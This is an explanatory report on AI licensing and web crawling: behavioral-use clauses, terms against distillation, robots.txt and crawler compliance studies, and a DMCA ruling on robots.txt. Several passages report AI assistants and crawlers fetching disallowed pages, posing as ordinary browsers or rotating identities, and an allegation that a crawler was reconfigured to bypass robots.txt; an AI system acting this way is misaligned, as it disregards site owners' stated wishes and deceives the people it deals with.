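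Even when every distributor passes the restrictions on, the wording may change. A license from BigCode, a project that builds models for writing code, lets distributors replace the original restrictions with "similar" ones that serve the same purpose, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses. The online license generator has its own medical clause, which allows medical advice from an accredited system or, in some cases, under a doctor's oversight. A clinic where a doctor checks each answer might comply with that clause and still violate BigScience's.

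Mitchell sketches a stronger license that would require each distributor to bind its users to the terms and enforce them, require suspected violations to be reported back up the chain, and let people harmed by a misuse sue. He suspects the existing license was partly meant to make developers feel better about releasing their work.

### How many models carry the clauses

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, records the license each uploader selects. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, found 174,163 licensed models there in January 2024. Responsible AI licenses (RAILs) covered 41,700 of them, or 24.0%, up from 209, about 1%, in September 2022. Only the open-source Apache license was more common, at 38.1%. Image generators drove much of the rise in RAILs, because Stable Diffusion came with one and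 people built thousands of variants of it. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads.

The same group's 2025 study covers 1,704,180 models. Almost 650,000 of them had any license, and RAILs covered 12.1% of those, compared with 61.5% for open-source licenses. McDuff and colleagues describe this as continued growth, and the number of models under RAILs did nearly double, to about 79,000. But RAILs' share of licensed models fell from about a quarter to about an eighth. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 study counted the license of Meta's Llama 2 separately and the later one may have sorted such licenses differently, but RAILs are not on their way to becoming the default.

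Some developers have switched between licenses with behavioral-use clauses and licenses without them. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached such clauses to its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT License, which has none. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source license and back to a RAIL. Developers appear unsure how useful the clauses are, and McDuff and colleagues think one reason is that no court has tested them.

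The 2025 study also examined 308 licenses that people created with the online generator between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests. Every license had to include 10 standard clauses, and users could add any of 15 others. The most popular additions forbade deceiving people (25% of licenses), defaming or harassing them (24%) and breaking the law (23%). Clauses about death or bodily harm were the least popular, at 13 or 14%. More than half of the licenses covered models and nearly half covered source code. The research-only type was the most common, so many users wanted to limit commercial use as well as harmful use. The sample includes only people who had already decided they wanted a RAIL, and the 10 standard clauses are not evidence of their preferences because nobody could remove them.

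### What is known about observance

Nobody has measured how often users obey behavioral-use clauses. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking this "severely lacking," and their 2025 paper mainly argues that such tools are needed. Code-scanning software can find a licensed component inside another program, but it can't detect how the owner uses that program. A developer gets no usage reports from a model running on someone else's computer. In 2020, Contractor and colleagues warned licensors to plan for this, for instance by asking for yearly audits or periodic reports of use, but BigScience's license requires neither.

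Most of the existing evidence is of violations. Henderson and Lemley point to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Almost all licenses for open image generators forbid uses that would include making such images, but people have made them in large numbers anyway. Henderson and Lemley also found that commercial chatbots would answer requests for medical, legal and financial advice that their makers' policies restricted. The companies had written these restrictions but had not built them into their products.

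A clause may well deter some people who read it, but there is no record of their decisions. There is better evidence that people obey rules against training on another model's output. In 2023, Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca from an OpenAI model's answers and limited it to academic research, partly because of OpenAI's terms. A prominent Google researcher reportedly quit over the company's use of ChatGPT data in training. These people had reputations to protect, whereas people who make fake nude pictures mostly hide their names.

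There appear to be no reported lawsuits in which a licensor enforced a behavioral-use clause against a user. Henderson and Lemley knew of none in early 2025 and could find only sanctions such as suspended accounts. Two suits come close, but neither is based on a license. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to undress people in photographs, under California's unfair competition law. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to produce harmful images with its AI service. Microsoft relied mainly on federal hacking and racketeering statutes.

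### Whether a court would enforce the clauses

A RAIL is written as a copyright license, so its strongest form of enforcement depends on copyright in the model's weights. An automated process sets the weights, so they probably fail the human-authorship requirement that also weakens share-alike terms on models. Henderson and Lemley add that the weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures.

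Meta came closest to testing this when it sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting copies of its first Llama model, whose weights had leaked in 2023. Some recipients contested the notices, the copies kept spreading, and Meta gave up without a court ruling on the question.

If copyright does protect model weights, a licensor suing for infringement would have to show that the forbidden uses are conditions of the permission, since breaking a covenant is only a breach of promise. The wording of BigScience's license supports both readings. Users may distribute the model "provided that" they pass the restrictions on, and that phrase helped Robert Jacobsen win his appeal over model-train software. But the list of forbidden uses opens with "You agree not to use", which reads as a promise. The license also states that the copyright permission is irrevocable, and no clause ends it when someone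 misuses the model.

Breaking a behavioral-use clause may not infringe copyright, however the clause is worded. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players who broke a rule against using bots in the online game World of Warcraft had not infringed copyright, because the rule had nothing to do with copying, distribution or the other rights that copyright reserves. Most behavioral-use clauses have the same weakness. For example, a clinic that uses a model to explain blood tests copies it no more than one that uses it to book appointments.

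Clauses against harmful uses are somewhat easier to defend under contract law. Henderson and Lemley think courts are less likely to find that copyright law displaces a ban on harmful uses than a ban on competition. A clause against impersonation, for example, protects people's identity and privacy, which copyright law does not address, so it can supply the extra element that a state-law claim needs to avoid being displaced. Narrow, specific clauses that have little to do with copying have the best chance of surviving. Henderson and Lemley still worry about the reasoning Judge Alsup used against X, because a licensor with no copyright in a model would be using boilerplate to control what the public does with it.

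A contract claim also needs a clear promise and a loss, and the promise is often vague. BigScience's list forbids any use that breaks any applicable law or regulation, anywhere, so a parking app could in theory violate the license by misreading a city ordinance. Kate Downing, a lawyer who advises on open-source licensing, argued in a 2023 post that AI licensing can't balance "open" with "responsible", and Henderson and Lemley cite her among those who had already doubted that such terms are enforceable. In a 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues found the same worry among developers. One of the four people they interviewed, all of whom had released work under a RAIL, said it was hard to tell modified licenses apart.

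If a court found the clinic in breach, BigScience could show almost no loss in dollars, even if the patient who misunderstood a blood test was badly hurt. The court might order the clinic to stop, but few research groups would pay lawyers to get that order.

### What the terms achieve without a court

Defenders of these licenses have mostly responded to the legal doubts by arguing that the terms are useful outside court. Contractor and colleagues saw a license as both a legal tool and a way to show other developers and governments that its author takes responsibility for the technology. Governments have begun to respond, and a French state body that advises regulators on digital matters has said it prefers open models whose licenses rule out unethical use.

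Mitchell agrees that a credible threat alone can deter people, at least those who read the terms and have something to lose. Henderson and Lemley accept much of this. A company's lawyers will often avoid a use that the license forbids even if they expect to win a lawsuit over it, because winning is expensive. Research on how people think about contracts also suggests that many feel obliged to keep promises the law would not enforce.

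Terms also give a company grounds to refuse service. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a talking imitation of Dean Phillips, then a candidate for president, and cited its usage policies. OpenAI didn't have to go to court or prove any loss. But this works only for models that stay on the company's servers. BigScience's license reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", yet the licensor has no connection to a copy of the weights that somebody has downloaded. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to a related license, includes the question of whether remote restriction is possible.

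*Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm* compares model providers' terms. It distinguishes the terms and conditions that users accept, which are arguably binding, from acceptable use policies and codes of conduct, which are vaguer and better suited to public relations. A company can rely on either to ban an account.

Henderson and Lemley object to relying on terms as signals, partly because unenforceable terms may deter the wrong people. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbade users to get around its safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing them in good faith. The image company Midjourney once threatened in its terms to come and find users who infringed copyright. Researchers were studying whether its model infringed copyright at the time, and Midjourney removed the passage after they complained. Henderson and Lemley also argue that such terms can persuade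 lawmakers that somebody is policing misuse when nobody is. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes several reforms, including penalties for companies that accumulate unenforceable terms.

Henderson and Lemley prefer legislation against harmful uses, though they acknowledge that the First Amendment stops American lawmakers from banning some kinds of hate speech and disinformation that a private license could forbid. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation and licensing in one area. It requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden, machine-readable labels into the content their systems make. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the labels working, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled them. The company must then stop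 using the system. This fills a gap that RAILs leave, because the duty to stop binds the licensee by law, whatever the status of the copyright.

### Terms against training rival models

The terms with the most commercial importance to developers forbid customers to use a model's output to train competing models. Unlike a RAIL, these terms usually bind people who opened an account and accepted them, and the companies that write them have large legal budgets. The table shows versions that Henderson and Lemley collected, and some companies have since changed their wording.

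| Terms | What they forbid |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Meta, Llama 2, July 2023 | Using the model or its output to improve any other large language model |
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Using the service to develop competing products, including by training AI models |
| Microsoft, July 2024 | Using its AI services or their data to create, train or improve another AI service |
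| Google, Gemini API, February 2025 | Using the service to develop models that compete with it |

With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama output to train other models and asked developers to start the names of models they build from Llama with "Llama". OpenAI and Anthropic have similar bans, which fit awkwardly with the rest of their contracts. Both companies assign the customer whatever rights they have in the output, although Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. The customer therefore owns the text, if anyone does, but still may not use it to train a competing model. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) explains such bans by arguing that the lasting advantage in AI comes mainly from what accumulates through training and customer feedback, and that companies use contracts to determine who keeps it.

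In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's output, but OpenAI did not sue. Many people spoke of stolen intellectual property, and Melissa Holyoak, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by violating OpenAI's policies.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation the next year in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a February 23 post that names three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional access rules. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, breaks the total down into about 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million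 for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic called for quick joint action by industry and governments, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about such breaches through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit.

So the companies went to the press, governments and each other. No suit for breach of these terms has been reported, although Anthropic believed it could identify who was responsible and count their exchanges, far more than most website owners know about a crawler.

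Variant's *License to Distill*, an analysis from an investment firm, sorts the claims Anthropic could bring over distillation into copyright, contract, and a mixed group of torts and statutes. The output is very unlikely to be protected by copyright. A contract claim looks stronger, because whoever opened the accounts had to accept the terms. But Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competition the terms least likely to survive a legal challenge, and they find the situation almost identical to the song-lyrics dispute in ML Genius v. Google. A court might also refuse to enforce the ban as a restraint on competition, and some states, including California, void noncompete agreements as a matter of public policy. Courts that follow the ProCD decision would be more likely to side with the developer. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, frames the dispute as whether distillation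 is theft or healthy competition.

Practical reasons may matter as much. A judgment against a company in China could be hard to collect, and a developer that got the output from a dataset someone else published has no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. The two companies would also be unsympathetic plaintiffs, since they trained their own models on material scraped from the web and defend that as fair use. Henderson and Lemley call this hypocrisy, and *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025), a commentary on the Indian law blog SpicyIP, opens with the same charge.

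In its dispute with Reddit, Anthropic argues that copyright law displaces a website's contract claims over scraped text. If Anthropic sued DeepSeek for training on Claude's answers, it would need a court to hold that copyright law does not displace a similar-looking claim. It could reduce the conflict by suing over the fake accounts and the regional restrictions, which concern access more than copying. But Reddit also built its case around access, so a win for Anthropic on that ground would give Reddit's lawyers a decision to cite.

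## Robots.txt: how it works and how often AI crawlers obey it

Reddit's case against Anthropic relies partly on Anthropic's public statements that its crawlers obey robots.txt. Most large AI developers have made similar statements about at least some of their crawlers. To benefit from these promises, a website owner needs only a few lines of text that name the right crawlers, not a signed contract or a registered copyright. Several groups have tried to measure how often crawlers obey those lines, and their results vary widely. One paper found that seven of nine crawlers obeyed in one test and one of 23 in another.

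### How the protocol works

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed robots.txt on a web mailing list in 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming his site. Search engines adopted it voluntarily. It remained an informal convention until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309. That document, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), sets out what a crawler must do to follow the standard and warns that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". An owner who needs to keep a page private should use a password, because listing the page in robots.txt makes its address public.

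The file sits at a fixed address, so a crawler visiting example.com looks for example.com/robots.txt. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch every page. If a server failure keeps the crawler from getting the file, it must assume that every page is off limits. A crawler may keep a copy of the file but shouldn't rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a crawler that follows the standard may miss a new rule for up to a day.

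The default is the reverse of copyright's, because an owner who writes nothing has let every crawler in.

### A short file, line by line

Suppose that the forum where the plumber explained the heating problem wants its threads to appear in AI search results but not in training data. Its file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /members/

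User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

Each block starts with a crawler's name, followed by the rules for that crawler. Crawlers send a line of text called a user-agent string with every request, and the name in the file should be part of that string. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, looks for its name, ignoring capitalization, and finds the first block. A single slash matches every address on the site, because every address begins with one, so GPTBot should fetch nothing.

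The second block applies to OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature. An address such as /members/anna matches both rules in that block, and the longer match takes precedence. The crawler may therefore read the threads but not the members' profiles. If an "allow" rule and a "disallow" rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the "allow" rule.

The asterisk in the last block stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name, though it is easy to misread as "all crawlers". OAI-SearchBot has its own block and ignores the last one, so the forum had to put the line about profiles in both. Otherwise, OpenAI's search crawler could have read the profiles even though they were closed to other crawlers.

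This file also lets in more training crawlers than the forum probably intended. The asterisk rule applies to Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, so both may collect every thread. OpenAI could then download the plumber's answer from Common Crawl's archive without GPTBot ever visiting the forum.

### What an owner cannot write in it

The protocol has two instructions, allow and disallow, and both concern only fetching. An owner can't use them to allow indexing but forbid training, allow training in exchange for payment, or request deletion of copies already taken. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Owners may add other lines, but the standard doesn't require crawlers to understand them.

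The rules also apply to web addresses, not to works. If a photographer's picture appears on her own site and on a fan's blog, a different file governs each copy, and she controls at most one of them. Many artists don't control the file even on their own sites. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters ran on one of eight hosting services. Only one of the eight, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit the file directly, and none of the artists who used it had done so. Squarespace offered a switch that adds ten AI crawlers to the file, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

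The researchers, most of them at the University of California, San Diego, also surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would obey. The team recruited through artists' own networks, so people who feel strongly about AI may have been more likely to answer, but the gap between wanting protection and using it is large. The lack of a rule in an artist's robots.txt file is therefore weak evidence that the artist has no objection to AI crawlers.

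### Training crawlers, search crawlers and page fetchers

AI companies work around the limited vocabulary of robots.txt by using a different name for each purpose, so a site owner can refuse a purpose by disallowing its name. The grouping below comes from *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), which bases most of it on the companies' own documentation.

| Type | Examples | Purpose |
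|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), CCBot (Common Crawl), Bytespider (ByteDance) | Collects pages in bulk, which developers use as training data |
| Search crawler | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | Indexes pages so that an AI search tool can find and cite them |
| User-triggered fetcher | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User | Loads a page when an assistant needs it to answer a user's question |
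| Control name | Google-Extended, Applebot-Extended | Fetches nothing, but governs how the company may use pages that its ordinary crawler collects |

Google-Extended is a name that site owners can disallow in robots.txt, but no crawler uses it. Googlebot collects pages for Google's search engine, and disallowing Google-Extended asks Google not to use those pages for some generative AI purposes. Liu and colleagues point out that robots.txt is therefore the only tool for this opt-out. A server can refuse GPTBot when it arrives, but there is no Google-Extended crawler to refuse, and refusing Googlebot would remove the site from Google's search results.

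Site owners have to trust AI companies to keep search crawling separate from training. OpenAI states in its documentation that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use one crawl for both purposes. If the site allows only OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI says it keeps the content out of training, but the owner cannot check this.

Companies disagree most about fetchers. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person started the request, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. OpenAI removed an earlier promise to comply in December 2025. Perplexity says that its own fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, and Google says the same of its user-triggered fetchers. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file.

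The argument for exempting fetchers, which open pages at an assistant user's request, is that they do much the same job as a browser, which doesn't check robots.txt when somebody clicks a link. But a browser shows people the page itself, with its advertisements and subscription offers, whereas an assistant may return only a summary. Koster and colleagues define crawlers as automated clients, which seems to include fetchers, but their example is a search engine that follows links from page to page. A site that disallows both of OpenAI's search-related names gives up its place in ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User may still open its pages. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, now blocks fetchers by default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements.

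### How many sites restrict AI crawlers

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, recorded the first wave of restrictions in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). They tracked changes to robots.txt files and terms of service on about 14,000 web domains that supplied three widely used collections of training text. In April 2023, almost none of the robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers. A year later, restrictions covered about 5% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) in one of the collections, C4, and 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources.

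Terms of service were much stricter than robots.txt. They restricted crawling for 45% of C4, so a developer that obeyed every robots.txt file could still have collected a great deal of text whose publishers forbade it in their terms. Sites also restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of other developers, which may have depended more on which companies the owners had heard of than on which they wanted to keep out. Because owners can't use robots.txt to refuse a particular use of their data directly, rules aimed at commercial training can also shut out archives and researchers.

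Growth then slowed. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12 to 14% of the most popular sites fully disallowed at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 8 to 10% of the others. But 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, many of them after their publishers had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

Counts from 2026 are similar. Andrews, in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, reports that 12.7% of 11,100 popular landing pages name an AI crawler in a disallow rule and 8.4% name GPTBot. Among newspapers, 64% name an AI crawler. Andrews works for Zyte, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells web scraping services. Cloudflare scanned 4,261 robots.txt files on October 5, 2026, and found that 546 of them, or 12.8%, disallowed GPTBot, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler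 Report* (2026). Part of the gap between the two GPTBot figures arises because Zyte counts all the sites in its list, including the quarter that have no valid file. Among sites with a valid file, Zyte's figure is about 11%.

Zyte's headline figure, that four in ten sites block AI bots, is much less reliable. It includes the 27.2% of sites that supposedly close everything to all bots with an asterisk rule. Yet *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, an article by Andrews based on the same research, puts the share of sites with a blanket disallow rule at 1.4%, and Liu and colleagues found fewer than 2%. It would also be strange if a quarter of the world's most popular sites had asked Google not to crawl them. The larger number probably includes many sites that close only some of their pages to all bots, as the forum does with its members' profiles.

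Businesses that depend on being found online seldom restrict AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of how visible sites are in AI answers, drew a random sample of startups from Y Combinator's directory. Of the 569 sites whose robots.txt rules they could read, 82% mentioned no AI crawler. Only 18 sites blocked a training crawler, and three blocked a search crawler. According to PPC Land, a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

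Some site owners block AI crawlers without naming them in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites twice, first under the name of an ordinary browser and then under names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. About 14% of the sites blocked the second visit. Only 2% of those sites also named the same crawlers in robots.txt, so counting robots.txt entries alone misses most of the sites that block them.

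### Experiments with crawlers

Kim and colleagues (2025) at Duke University tested compliance by changing the robots.txt file on the university's websites in three steps. The mildest version asked bots to wait between requests, and the strictest asked nearly all of them to stay out. The researchers used server logs to follow 130 self-identified bots for 40 days and found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Bots from search engine optimization companies, which help websites rank higher, obeyed most often. Search engine crawlers were among the least obedient, and AI assistants and AI training crawlers fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely requested the file.

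Search engines may look worse in this ranking than they are. The request to wait uses a line called Crawl-delay, which RFC 9309 doesn't define and Google has long ignored, so a search crawler can fail that part of the test while following the standard. Some apparent violations also came from bots falsely using the name of a compliant one. One university's websites may also attract a different mix of visitors from a newspaper's.

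Liu and colleagues built two small websites. The robots.txt file on one disallowed every crawler, and the file on the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although it had obeyed when the researchers triggered it themselves.

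The same team also tested third-party apps in ChatGPT's store, which can fetch web pages with their own crawlers. They asked thousands of these apps to open a page on the test sites and identified 23 crawlers behind them. One read robots.txt and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. Although the large companies' own crawlers mostly complied, a ChatGPT user could still get a disallowed page through a third-party app.

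*Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a smaller version of this test, which the trade publication Search Engine World ran in 2026. Its staff gave 12 assistants two secret links each, one to an open page and one to a disallowed page, and put a code number on every page to prove that the assistant had read it. Nine assistants opened the disallowed page. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not, even though the developers of ChatGPT and Perplexity say those assistants needn't follow the rule. Microsoft Copilot got the page through an outside scraping company. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, sent requests from 17 addresses in several countries, all labeled as coming from a person using a Mac. The test covered one site in one round, so one changed setting at any of the companies could alter the score.

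### TollBit's counts

TollBit sells publishers tools for blocking AI bots or charging them for access, so it benefits when publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work. It can also see traffic on many publishers' sites, which academic researchers usually can't. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. For the last quarter of 2025, Digiday reports TollBit figures of 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT. WIRED gave 13% for the same quarter, and the two reports have not been reconciled.

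TollBit's report on the first half of 2026, "The Bad Bots", found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites reached pages that those sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. Digiday reports that bots ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. TollBit's cofounder Olivia Joslin guessed that this was because developers were looking for text in more languages.

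The figures of 3%, 13%, 30% and 15% can't be read as a trend, because the first three are shares of requests and the last is a share of fetchers. The "nearly half" figure is a share of websites. Search Engine Journal notes that TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised, so ChatGPT-User scores badly for doing something that OpenAI's documentation allows. A publisher whose pages were taken may reasonably not care about the difference, but it matters a great deal when judging whether developers keep their word.

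A low score can also mean that few site owners have asked the bot to stay away, which leaves it few rules to break. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

ChatGPT's fetcher obeyed robots.txt in both tests in which people deliberately triggered it, but it has one of the worst compliance records in TollBit's logs. It may behave differently in different parts of the product, its behavior may have changed over time, or some visitors using its name may be impostors. Checking each visitor's IP address against OpenAI's published list would identify the impostors.

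### One log, four compliance rates

Suppose the forum changes its robots.txt file to bar all crawlers from its answer pages but leaves the rest of the site open. During the next week, ten AI bots visit under their own names. Eight read the file and stay away from the answer pages. One reads the file and takes 200 answer pages anyway, and another never requests the file and takes 100. Together the ten bots also make 1,700 requests for open pages.

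The log contains another 3,000 requests for answer pages, sent under the names of ordinary browsers. They came from data centers, faster than anyone could read the pages. The forum's administrator suspects that AI companies sent them but can't prove it.

| What the administrator counts | Calculation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Named bots that read the file | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| All named bots | 8 of 10 | 80% |
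| Requests from named bots | 1,700 of 2,000 | 85% |
| Requests from named and suspected bots | 1,700 of 5,000 | 34% |

All four calculations are correct. A developer arguing that voluntary rules work would quote the 89%, while a company selling protection against bots would quote the 34%. Kim and colleagues' compliance results are closer to the upper rows because they mainly describe bots that identify themselves. Most of the third-party apps that Liu and colleagues tested never read robots.txt, so they would lower the figure in the second row without affecting the first.

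Counting requests creates another distortion, because an obedient bot makes no requests for closed pages. If the forum closed its whole site, the eight obedient bots would fetch only the robots.txt file, and every page request from a named bot would come from one of the two violators. Compliance measured by requests would fall to zero, although eight of the ten bots still obeyed. A rising bypass rate may therefore mean that bots are behaving worse or that owners are closing more pages.

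The 3,000 suspicious requests are the hardest to classify. The administrator's suspicion is reasonable, because Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler, using undeclared names and changing networks. But a price comparison service or a spammer could leave the same traces. Even the largest observers see only their own part of the web. Fortune (2026) reports that bots overtook humans online in June 2026 according to Cloudflare, but in 2023 according to the French security company Thales.

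### Pages that reach a chatbot through someone else

Even a complete record of crawler visits would not show where a chatbot got its information. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to trace it by building 20 websites about invented people and companies and giving each visiting crawler a different version of the facts. One crawler might read that a woman came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites and checked which crawler's version they repeated.

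The researchers could trace 18 of the chatbots. Six repeated facts that the sites had shown only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers, and Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, appeared to rotate through a long list of browser identities. Ten repeated facts that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. This was expected for some, since Google's Gemini uses Google's index and Claude's use of Brave's search engine is public knowledge. But Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen also repeated facts shown to Googlebot, and the researchers found no public documentation of that.

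The team then took ten of the sites offline and put a robots.txt file on the other ten that disallowed all bots. Over the following two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned information from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai consistently stopped in both cases and resumed when the sites reopened. The other chatbots' crawlers may not have broken any rule, because the companies or their search providers could have kept copies from the months when the sites were open. The researchers did not test sites that were closed from the beginning, which would be a fairer test of robots.txt.

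Even if an established forum disallowed every AI crawler by name and all of them obeyed, a chatbot could still repeat a plumber's answer from the forum by using a search engine's index. To prevent that, the forum would have to leave the search engines as well, and people with a faulty boiler could no longer find the answer through search.

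## What the law does when a developer ignores a machine-readable signal

In the United States, no statute requires a training crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot to obey a site's robots.txt file. Site owners have tried to use a law against breaking digital locks, but a federal judge rejected that attempt in December 2025. In the European Union, a 2019 directive gives some signals legal force. A commercial developer that copies a work after the owner has validly opted out loses the exception that would have made the copying lawful. European courts are still deciding which signals count as valid opt-outs.

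### The American law on digital locks

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, partly to stop people from cracking the encryption on films and software. Section 1201 forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. It also forbids supplying tools or services for that purpose. Subsection 1201(b) covers tools that defeat limits on what people can do with a work once they have access to it. For example, a password on a streaming site controls access, while software that stops subscribers from saving a film controls copying.

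Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor ordinarily has to supply some information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Google has lost two rulings partly because of the words about the owner's authority. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing or disabling it without the owner's authority.

Section 1201 appeals to site owners for two reasons. They can recover $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss. Their claim may also survive a finding of fair use, because it concerns how the developer got access to the text, not how it used it. Courts disagree on the second point. The Federal Circuit required a connection between circumvention and copyright infringement in a 2004 case about garage door openers, but the Ninth Circuit did not in MDY v. Blizzard, a case about a World of Warcraft bot.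 Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, a developer could owe damages for every page it accessed through circumvention even if a court found its training to be fair use.

### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis publishes more than 45 titles, including CNET, Mashable and IGN. It earns money mainly from advertising, licensing and commissions, so it seldom puts articles behind a paywall. Its suit against OpenAI alleged that GPTBot had copied articles even though the sites' robots.txt files disallowed it, in violation of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

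On December 15, 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim that ignoring a robots.txt file is circumvention. He wrote that the file controls access to a web page no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a crawler can reach the page by ignoring the request, without needing any information or going through any process. He added that ignoring the file would not be circumvention even if the file did control access, because circumvention requires an act that disables the measure, such as decrypting a work or breaking into a computer system.

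Ziff Davis relied on Healthcare Advocates v. Harding, a 2007 decision from Pennsylvania that treated robots.txt as an access control. That case involved the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The Archive's software enforced a site's robots.txt file against the Archive's own visitors, so the file stopped them from opening the archived pages. Stein distinguished the case on that ground, and the 2007 court had itself warned against reading its finding as a general rule. OpenAI controls GPTBot's software, so a robots.txt file stops GPTBot only if OpenAI programs it to comply.

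Ziff Davis then tried to amend its complaint. The new version alleged that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file. It also alleged that OpenAI's employees had found that obeying the file hindered their work, and that the company then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. On December 18, Stein refused the amendment as futile. He assumed the allegations were true and held that they defeated the claim, because a file that works only when the bot's maker chooses to obey it does not control access.

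The second order is harder on publishers than the first. Under it, section 1201 would give Ziff Davis no remedy even if OpenAI had promised to obey the robots.txt file and then deliberately stopped, as alleged. Ziff Davis had a reasonable argument that reprogramming a compliant bot is itself a kind of bypass, but the statute defines an access control by how the measure ordinarily works, and most crawlers' voluntary compliance is not part of the measure.

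The Canadian lawyer Sookman's blog describes the first order as the first ruling of its kind in AI copyright litigation. The Toronto Star and other Canadian publishers have made similar claims against OpenAI in Ontario. Canada's rules on digital locks resemble the American ones, so a court there might look to Stein's reasoning. In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the law professor Eric Goldman expects scrapers to cite the decision in other kinds of cases. The Supreme Court has suggested that liability under the federal anti-hacking statute depends on whether a site's technological gates are up or down, and a robots.txt file, like a "keep off the grass" sign, does not seem to be a gate.

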